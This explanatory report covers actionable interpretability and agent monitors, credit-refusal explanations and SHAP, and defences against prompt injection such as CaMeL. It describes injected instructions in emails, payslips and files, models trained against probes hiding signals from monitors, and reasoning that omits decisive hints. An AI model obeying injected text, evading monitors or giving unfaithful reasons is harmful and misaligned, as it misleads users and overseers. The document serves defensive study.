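The Baseten monitors are an unusually practical product for interpretability research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) examines why the field has struggled to produce such products. It calls interpretability work actionable if its insights into a model help people choose actions that serve a purpose outside interpretability, such as making the model safer. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Pausing an agent because a probe has detected signs of cheating would count, but a better map of the model's features would count only if someone used it for a purpose outside interpretability.

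They grade work on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation, which is how well the researchers have shown that it helps. The Baseten monitors score high on concreteness, since a company can respond to an alarm by pausing the session or sending it for review. The reported recall and false-positive rates are some validation, but a harder test, and one closer to the definition, is whether companies that act on the alarms have fewer incidents.

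Lack of access is one barrier. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, but most companies build their agents on closed models. Orgad and colleagues observe that fears about the most powerful models motivate much of the research, yet outside researchers often can't examine those models. Companies that use closed models can still monitor what an agent writes and does. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a two-stage system for this, which is already in internal use and can also take in safety signals from OpenAI.

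Expertise is another barrier. Orgad and colleagues say that users of interpretability methods need a deep understanding of a model's internals and familiarity with specialised software. People outside the field rarely have either and have little reason to acquire them when a simpler method exists. A hosted monitor removes much of this work, but the customer still has to choose a threshold, estimate its own rate of bad sessions and judge whether the probe responds to the right thing.

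Simpler methods often exist, but Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers compare their methods mainly with one another. They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, which a company would try first. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a model (changing its behaviour). Monitoring is a different task, so the result doesn't show that Goodfire's probes are worse than a prompted judge, but it is a reason for a buyer to ask for the comparison. The LessWrong page for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes similar advice, to use a language model for most classification and a probe only in certain situations. Checking every exchange of a busy agent is probably one of those situations, because the cost of a judge grows with traffic.

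Incentives help explain why the comparisons are missing. Researchers can publish a method because it is new, without showing that anyone can use it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Applied machine learning has established benchmarks that a new method must beat, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. The papers also tend to use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word, so a company can't tell whether the results would hold for an agent that works for an hour.

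Some researchers think practical use is the wrong standard. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, argues for work driven by curiosity, because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues don't disagree, and they don't expect every project to lead to an application at once. They support Bau's point with an early account of how certain layers store information, which proposed no specific action but later inspired methods for editing what a model has learned. But they argue that the field as a whole will have more effect if it keeps track of what its findings make possible. They add that applications are good for the science, since a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis.

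This reply concedes most of Bau's argument, and the remaining dispute is about how to judge papers. If reviewers adopted actionability as a core criterion, exploratory papers would probably be harder to publish, regardless of the proposal's aim. But under the present arrangement, deployers have to rely on suppliers for comparisons that researchers could have made independently.

### Who buys interpretability

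Goodfire has presented itself as a supplier to both model developers and companies that use models. When Goodfire raised $150 million in early 2026, Latent Space described the company as intent on "landing real enterprise deployments". Goodfire named two main uses for its platform: designing models, which included monitoring them in use, and making scientific discoveries from what models had learned.

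Much of Goodfire's work since then has been for people who train models. Its tool Silico plans and runs experiments for teams that want to investigate or debug their own models, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. In September, Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes its models and training methods, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to training data. In November, Goodfire announced a way to use probes during training to reward a model for solving a problem in the right way as well as for getting the answer. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Goodfire has tested it only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. If the technique spreads, it may make monitoring harder, because a model trained against a probe could learn to hide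 the signal instead of giving up the behaviour. A deployer's probe for the same signal would then miss the behaviour.

The clearest sign of demand from laboratories came on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside the company. The others are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models for safety risks. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, look for the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

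Goodfire's role is therefore closer to a technical supplier's than an auditor's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the whole programme because OpenAI controls much of the assessors' access, and calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

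The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire had also discussed an acquisition or a partnership. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, a senior OpenAI manager proposed a price of more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

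That reasoning suggests Goodfire's managers see developers as their main market. Laboratories have the activations, the staff to interpret them and, after the incidents of 2026, an urgent reason to look inside their models. An ordinary business usually has none of these. Companies that take an open-weight model and train it further for their own product fall between the two. Baseten claimed in its funding announcement, as reported by SVDaily, that leading application companies spend 30% to 50% of their model budgets on custom and further-trained models. These companies are natural customers for the Baseten monitors, but there are few of them, since only about a tenth of the AI developers in Menlo's survey train models further.

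Most other deployers will probably benefit from interpretability only through a laboratory or a host. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may benefit if Goodfire's researchers find a fault during training and OpenAI corrects it, but the bank would have no alarm of its own to alert it if an agent misbehaved on its systems.

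## Explaining credit decisions

Lenders have long used an older branch of interpretability, whose methods estimate how much each input, such as an applicant's income, contributed to a prediction. Many of these methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas Goodfire's probes need access to its activations. Lenders had a practical reason to adopt these methods, because American law requires them to explain why they refuse credit.

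### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, prohibit discrimination in lending. They also require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must send a letter, called an adverse-action notice, that gives specific reasons or tells the applicant about the right to ask for them.

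The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains the requirement in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose the principal reasons for its decision, and they must accurately describe factors that it actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for a refusal, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

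The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But a lender can't simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, according to the passage of Regulation B quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. If a lender scores an application and an employee then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

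### Whether the guidance on complex models still stands

Machine learning made this duty harder to meet, because a model can combine hundreds of inputs in ways that its developers can't easily follow. In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately describe the decision.

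The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that it withdrew together, by the count of the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025). But the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, and the official commentary still required accuracy in August 2026.

The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists core changes to the rules on unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, but none to the rules on notices. Two organisations have sued over the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

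A lender that uses a neural network still owes a refused applicant accurate reasons, but has less official advice on how to produce them. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), by the law firm Venable, suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself. It also warns that state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

### Supervisors' guidance on model risk

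Bank supervisors have a separate reason to ask how a model works. A faulty one can lose the bank money, a danger they call model risk. From 2011 the main guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. Supervisors were therefore dealing with such models decades before the present wave of AI.

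A central idea in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is effective challenge, a critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. Reviewers assess the model's design, compare its predictions with real outcomes and monitor it in use. Where it isn't practical to assess a model's theory, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. A reviewer might find, for example, that a model for predicting loan defaults relies heavily on the applicant's type of phone, and doubt that this will still predict default in two years. The guidance also describes validating vendors' models as sound practice, even when a vendor keeps its code secret.

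The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if a poorly managed model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An inaccurate adverse-action notice would violate the law, so the duty to give reasons is probably a stronger incentive than the guidance to explain a credit model.

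### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a person subject to an automated decision can request meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A firm that only sells scores can therefore also have to provide an explanation.

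The court's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* set out what that explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of the case, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

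The court suggested that a company could explain a credit decision by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An American lender can give "length of residence" as a reason for refusing credit without explaining further. A European company would have to explain how it used the length of residence, perhaps by adding that two more years at the same address would have led to acceptance.

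### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.30, when the average is 0.10. To find the main reasons for the higher estimate, the lender has to divide the difference of 0.20 among the applicant's characteristics. This is difficult because characteristics interact. Heavy debt may raise the risk more when income is low.

The best-known solution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and credit each of them with the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. That amount depends on who joined earlier, so a member's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

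φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of members, v(S) is what a set S of members would earn on its own, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't include member i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the values add up to the group's total gain and that a member who never adds anything gets nothing.

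*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on this idea in a method called SHAP. The model's inputs take the place of the members, and v(S) is the expected prediction for someone when the lender knows only that person's values for the inputs in S.

| What the lender knows | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Income only | 0.14 |
| Debt only | 0.20 |
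| Income and debt | 0.30 |

Two inputs can come in two orders. If income comes first, it adds 0.04 and debt then adds 0.16. If debt comes first, each adds 0.10. The averages are:

φ(income) = (0.04 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.07

φ(debt) = (0.16 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.13

Income alone accounts for 0.04 of the 0.20 rise, and debt alone for 0.10. The remaining 0.06 comes from their combination. The Shapley rule splits it equally, which gives income 0.07 and debt 0.13.

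Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. The software usually can't try every set of inputs, because 30 inputs form more than a billion sets. One version, Kernel SHAP, tries a sample of sets and works with any model that a lender can query. Another, Tree SHAP, calculates SHAP values quickly for models made of decision trees by using the trees' structure.

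### From attribution scores to printed reasons

An applicant can't do much with a figure such as 0.13. To turn such figures into reasons, the lender has to make several choices that the mathematics doesn't determine.

One is whom to compare the applicant with. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit-scoring systems. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum. Suppose a traditional scorecard adds up points for three factors and has a pass mark of 100:

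| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 40 | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 110 | 103 | 50 | 43 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason, while the second gives length of residence. With more factors, the choice of method could also change which reasons are listed. The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to a refused applicant, because it shows where he or she fell short.

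On a scorecard like this one, the shortfalls equal the SHAP values with the signs reversed, as long as SHAP uses the same comparison group and fills in missing inputs independently of the others. The factors don't interact, so the order in which SHAP adds them doesn't matter. A more complex model has no separate points for each factor. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results, but a lender that uses SHAP on a complex model has to argue that its results qualify.

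The lender must also decide which inputs to group together. In one model, three measures of card debt might each add 0.03 to the estimated risk, while income adds 0.05. Income comes first if the lender ranks all four separately, but card debt comes first, with 0.09, if it combines the three measures. Combining them keeps one problem from filling three of the four places, but a label that covers too much may no longer be specific.

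The lender then has to write a phrase for each input or group. If the input is the age of the applicant's newest account, "length of credit history" would be inaccurate, because a person with a long history can open a new account. Finally, the lender drops the inputs that lowered the risk, ranks the others and decides how many to list. In the example of income and debt, the notice would list debt and then income. A limit of four reasons is arbitrary if the fourth and fifth are almost equal, and the lender is still not allowed to leave out a principal reason.

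### Objections to explaining a model afterwards

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular explanation methods often gave different results about which inputs mattered most to the same decision. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to resolve these differences, and some relied on a method they liked.

Even two versions of SHAP can explain the same decision differently. Suppose applicants' salaries and rents rise and fall together, but the model uses only salary. One version fills in a missing salary with values typical of people who pay the same rent. It attributes part of the decision to rent, because rent helps predict salary. The other version fills in salaries at random from all applicants and attributes none of the decision to rent. American lenders have good reason to prefer the second version,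 since the notice may cite only factors that the system scored. But that version also tests the model on unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a one-year-old credit file and 20 years of mortgage payments.

A defender of these methods can reply that the regulation allows more than one method. A lender can choose one in advance, document it and check whether small changes in the settings alter the printed reasons. This prevents the lender from picking whichever explanation looks best, although the chosen method can still give misleading reasons every time.

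Another objection is that an attribution may not identify a cause or a change that would help the applicant. Income's share of 0.07 doesn't mean that a pay rise would cut the predicted risk by 0.07, and a lower prediction wouldn't prove that the applicant had become more likely to repay. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" in an explanation might borrow money for a newer car, and the loan could worsen their score.

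Lenders can answer that American law requires the notice only to account for a past decision. This is a fair legal defence, but many applicants will read the notice as advice anyway. The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested is more useful to them, because it names a change that would have altered the result. To find one, a lender would have to search for small changes that would have got the applicant approved, which SHAP doesn't do. The lender would also have to limit the search to things that people can change, since "five more years of credit history" is no help to someone who needs a loan now.

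Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects after-the-fact explanations for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. She wants lenders and others to use models that people can understand directly, such as short scorecards. She argues that this usually reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs, as credit data mostly do. In a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team built an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried.

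SHAP values add up exactly to the prediction, but that doesn't answer the charge of unfaithfulness. Very different models can give an applicant identical values, so the values leave out a lot about how the model works. The commercial argument for using complex models is stronger. On a large loan book, a slight gain in accuracy can be worth a great deal of money, and a lender that buys a score from a vendor may have no say in its design. A scorecard with hundreds of overlapping factors isn't easy to understand either.

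Rudin still seems to have the stronger argument for ordinary credit decisions. When a model only adds up points, there are no interactions between factors to divide, so writing a notice takes much less judgement. A lender that prefers a complex model should at least measure how much more accurate it is than the best simple one.

### Language models in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on AI models before taking further steps. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. This report calls it the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) framework because "super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI.

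Banks that use AI in credit decisions still have the full duty to give reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports the OCC's position that the technology doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. When examiners judge a system's risk, they can consider whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse-action notice. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

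Independent review carries over too, but a bank may have to repeat it more often. A scorecard stays the same until the lender changes it, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question, and its provider can update it. Validating such systems once may not be enough, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

SHAP is much less useful when a bank uses a language model. A conventional credit model's inputs, such as income and debt, can appear in a notice as reasons for a refusal. A language model's inputs are tokens, and the bank couldn't give the word "not" as a reason even if it calculated how much that word contributed to the refusal. The bank could instead measure the effect of whole paragraphs or documents. The results would be easier to read, but the bank would have to run the model many more times,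 and an application with a paragraph missing may not be a realistic comparison.

A lender can simply ask the model for its reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. If a model's explanation of a credit refusal similarly left out the decisive factor, a notice based on it would be inaccurate.

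A bank can avoid most of this problem by keeping the language model out of the decision. The model could extract income and debts from payslips and bank statements, and the bank could then use a scorecard to make the decision and identify the reasons for it. Applicants would still find it hard to spot extraction mistakes. If the model misread a monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500, the notice could correctly give income as the reason without showing the wrong figure. If a bank uses a language model to review applications that have already passed the scorecard, the CFPB's rule for two-stage decisions suggests that the reasons for a refusal must come from the model's review, where they are hardest to establish.

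## Defending workplace assistants against prompt injection

If a bank uses a language model to read payslips, an applicant could add a sentence to one telling the model to report a higher income. This is called prompt injection, and it becomes more dangerous when the model can also take actions.

Companies now connect assistants to email, calendars and shared files, so staff can ask them to summarise a long thread or send a document to a client. TechInformed reports that 87% of organisations in a January 2026 survey by the security firm Proofpoint were using AI assistants beyond the pilot stage. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to an assistant connected to that inbox.

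### Why the problem arises

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, soon applied it to assistants of this kind. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant called Marvin that could update a to-do list from a colleague's email. Marvin might also receive an email from a stranger telling it to delete the whole inbox.

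Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the website's database runs it. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from the user's text, so the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The developer's instructions, the employee's request and the contents of an email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

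In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they can fix SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can always find some way to trick it into using its privileges for them. OpenAI has similarly written that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*.

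Customers of a hosted assistant depend on its supplier to fix particular flaws. In 2025 Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed a company's data without any action by the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, which customers couldn't have done themselves, and said it knew of no case in which the flaw had been exploited against them.

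Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

### Training, marking and filtering

A supplier can train a model to put the user's instructions ahead of any that appear in a document. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to recognise and ignore injected instructions. It reports fewer successful attacks and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks, but adds that no model is completely immune. Customers get this protection with the model. A company that runs an open-weight model could train it further, but would need realistic attacks to train on.

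Developers can also mark untrusted text, for example by putting an email between tags and telling the model that everything inside them is data. Whoever writes the prompt can do this, either the vendor of a bought assistant or the company that builds its own. Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder, according to David C. It takes almost no effort, but the model can still follow instructions inside the tags.

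A similar measure is to repeat the employee's request after the untrusted text. Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks, such as managing email, using online banking and booking travel. In its 629 security tests, a tool returns data that contains an injected instruction. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), one model under attack completed 70% of tasks when the request was repeated, up from 61% when it was not.

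Suppliers and deployers can both install a guardrail classifier that checks incoming text for injected instructions. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that assistants with such filters ran about as fast as undefended ones, or faster. But a filter can remove information that the assistant needs. One filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections* cut task completion under attack from 61% to 32%. The undefended model faced the same attacks, so the fall can't be explained by the AgentDojo tasks that are impossible under attack whatever the defence. In those tasks, the injected text replaces the bill that the assistant has to pay.

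High detection rates are less reassuring in security than elsewhere, because an attacker can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" for this reason. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Filters, marking and training all make attacks harder, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and other research have found that such defences remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

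### How CaMeL handles a request

The alternative is to design the system so that injected text can do little harm even when the model follows it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The assistant's developer can apply this principle in full, but a company that buys an assistant can usually change only its settings and permissions.

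The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models, an idea from Willison's 2023 post. The privileged model plans the task without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Both can be closed models.

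Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model works from Ana's request alone. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python, along these lines:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
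title = ask_quarantined_model("Document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

If the notes contain an injected instruction to delete Ana's files, the assistant won't follow it, because the plan has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) relates this to control-flow integrity, a security property that restricts a program to the paths its policy permits. Untrusted text can still influence which planned path the assistant takes. If Ana had asked it to send the document only if Bob had signed a contract, a false statement in the notes could change whether the assistant sends it.

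A fixed plan also doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Someone who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with another, and the assistant would follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this gap in Willison's design and added labels to close it.

CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, a program that carries out the steps one by one. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. The labels travel with the data. If the plan produces a value z from two others, x and y, then z has the sources of both, and only people who may read both x and y may read z:

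sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the example, Ana, Bob and their colleague Chen may read the notes, but only Ana and Bob may read the document. The assistant found the document through a title in the notes, so the document's permitted readers are the people on both lists, Ana and Bob. The document's sources include the notes as well as the file store.

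Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy. This is a short piece of ordinary code that receives the name of the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or refuses the action. No language model takes part in the decision, so an attacker can't talk the policy into a different answer. Suppose the company's policy for email is that the recipient must already have permission to read the attachment:

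| What the notes contain | What the assistant tries to send | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | The requested document to Bob | The policy allows it |
| An outsider's address in place of Bob's | The requested document to the outsider | The policy refuses it, or the assistant asks Ana |
| The name of a different document | The different document to Bob | The policy allows it only if Bob may read that document |

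In the last case, Bob may get the wrong document, but nobody sees anything they aren't allowed to see. CaMeL limits what injected text can do, but doesn't guarantee that the result is right. If Ana asked only for a summary of the notes, injected text could still make the summary false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this kind of manipulated output as one of three gaps in the design. The second is that CaMeL trusts the user's request, which is a problem if an employee pastes text from a website into it. The third is that side channels, such as the time a step takes, can reveal information indirectly.

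Companies can also choose a stricter policy. In an example from Willison, the assistant must ask before sending an email unless the recipient's address is trusted. Ana might then have to approve even the correct email, because the address came from notes that other people can edit.

### What the protection costs

In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Other teams have since run CaMeL and found a much larger drop in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies off and on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version on the whole benchmark.

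| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks with GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Banking tasks with GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Banking tasks with MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| Banking tasks with MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |
| All tasks, adapted version | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

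These results come from teams with rival designs, and they aren't directly comparable with the original figures because the teams used different models and versions of the software. The 16 banking tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. A benchmark may overstate how many tasks would fail at a company, because a payment refused by a policy counts as a failure in the test, whereas an employee might approve it. Still, two independent runs, done either with policies on or with an adapted version, gave completion rates of 30% to 38%, so a company shouldn't count on the original 77%.

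The banking results also show the separate effects of the fixed plan and the policies. With the policies off, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never include. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. These results may understate the value of the policies, because AgentDojo's designers describe its original attacks as relatively simple. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would concentrate on the data, where the policies matter most.

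Policies block so many tasks because ordinary work often depends on untrusted text. An employee who asks an assistant to pay an invoice wants it to use the account number in the invoice, even though an outsider wrote it. A rule that only trusted data may determine a payment makes this task impossible. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can include exceptions in its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Each exception allows a particular value, such as the account number in this invoice, for a particular use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with its checks on.

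Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks against Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file. A person would have to notice that the payment looked wrong.

Other researchers have tried to make such systems less restrictive or less wasteful. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data, but it lets the planning model see a tool's result unless that would raise the conversation's security label. The planner can therefore react to trusted information as it arrives. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their system can find a missing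 approval step and ask the model to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached the disconnection, after running all the earlier steps.

CaMeL also slows assistants down. In *AttriGuard*, assistants using CaMeL took about 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, 10 to 100 times slower than without a defence. Few employees would wait nearly three minutes for an assistant to forward a document they could send themselves in one minute. A company could save some time and money by using a small quarantined model. If it ran that model on its own machines, the provider of the privileged model would never receive the contents of the company's emails, which is close to what Rakuten wanted from its filter.

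### What companies can adopt now

There is little public evidence of companies using CaMeL with their employees' real email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* described it in 2025 as an academic prototype and set out the work needed to make it ready for enterprises. The simpler rules based on the same principle are much easier to adopt, but there is also little public evidence of how widely companies apply them.

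One defence is to narrow the assistant's permissions. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that opens a stranger's email could then propose a meeting time, as the stranger could, but couldn't search the customer database. This matters most for assistants that deal with the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers these more exposed to untrusted text than assistants used inside an organisation.

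The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies' agents often exceed their intended permissions in routine operation. Zenity, which commissioned the survey, sells security for agents, so it has an interest in this finding. But the problem is plausible, because an assistant that works through an employee's account can often open everything the employee can, including folders the employee has forgotten about.

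Companies can also limit combinations of permissions. In June 2025 Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An assistant with all three can receive a malicious instruction, find something confidential and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this. Under Meta's similar Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, an agent that needs all three kinds of access shouldn't work without human supervision.

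A company can enforce this without understanding how the model works. It could give staff one assistant that reads outside email but can't open internal files, and another that searches internal files but can't contact anyone outside. But neither could answer a customer's email with details from the customer's account, which is one of the more valuable things an assistant could do.

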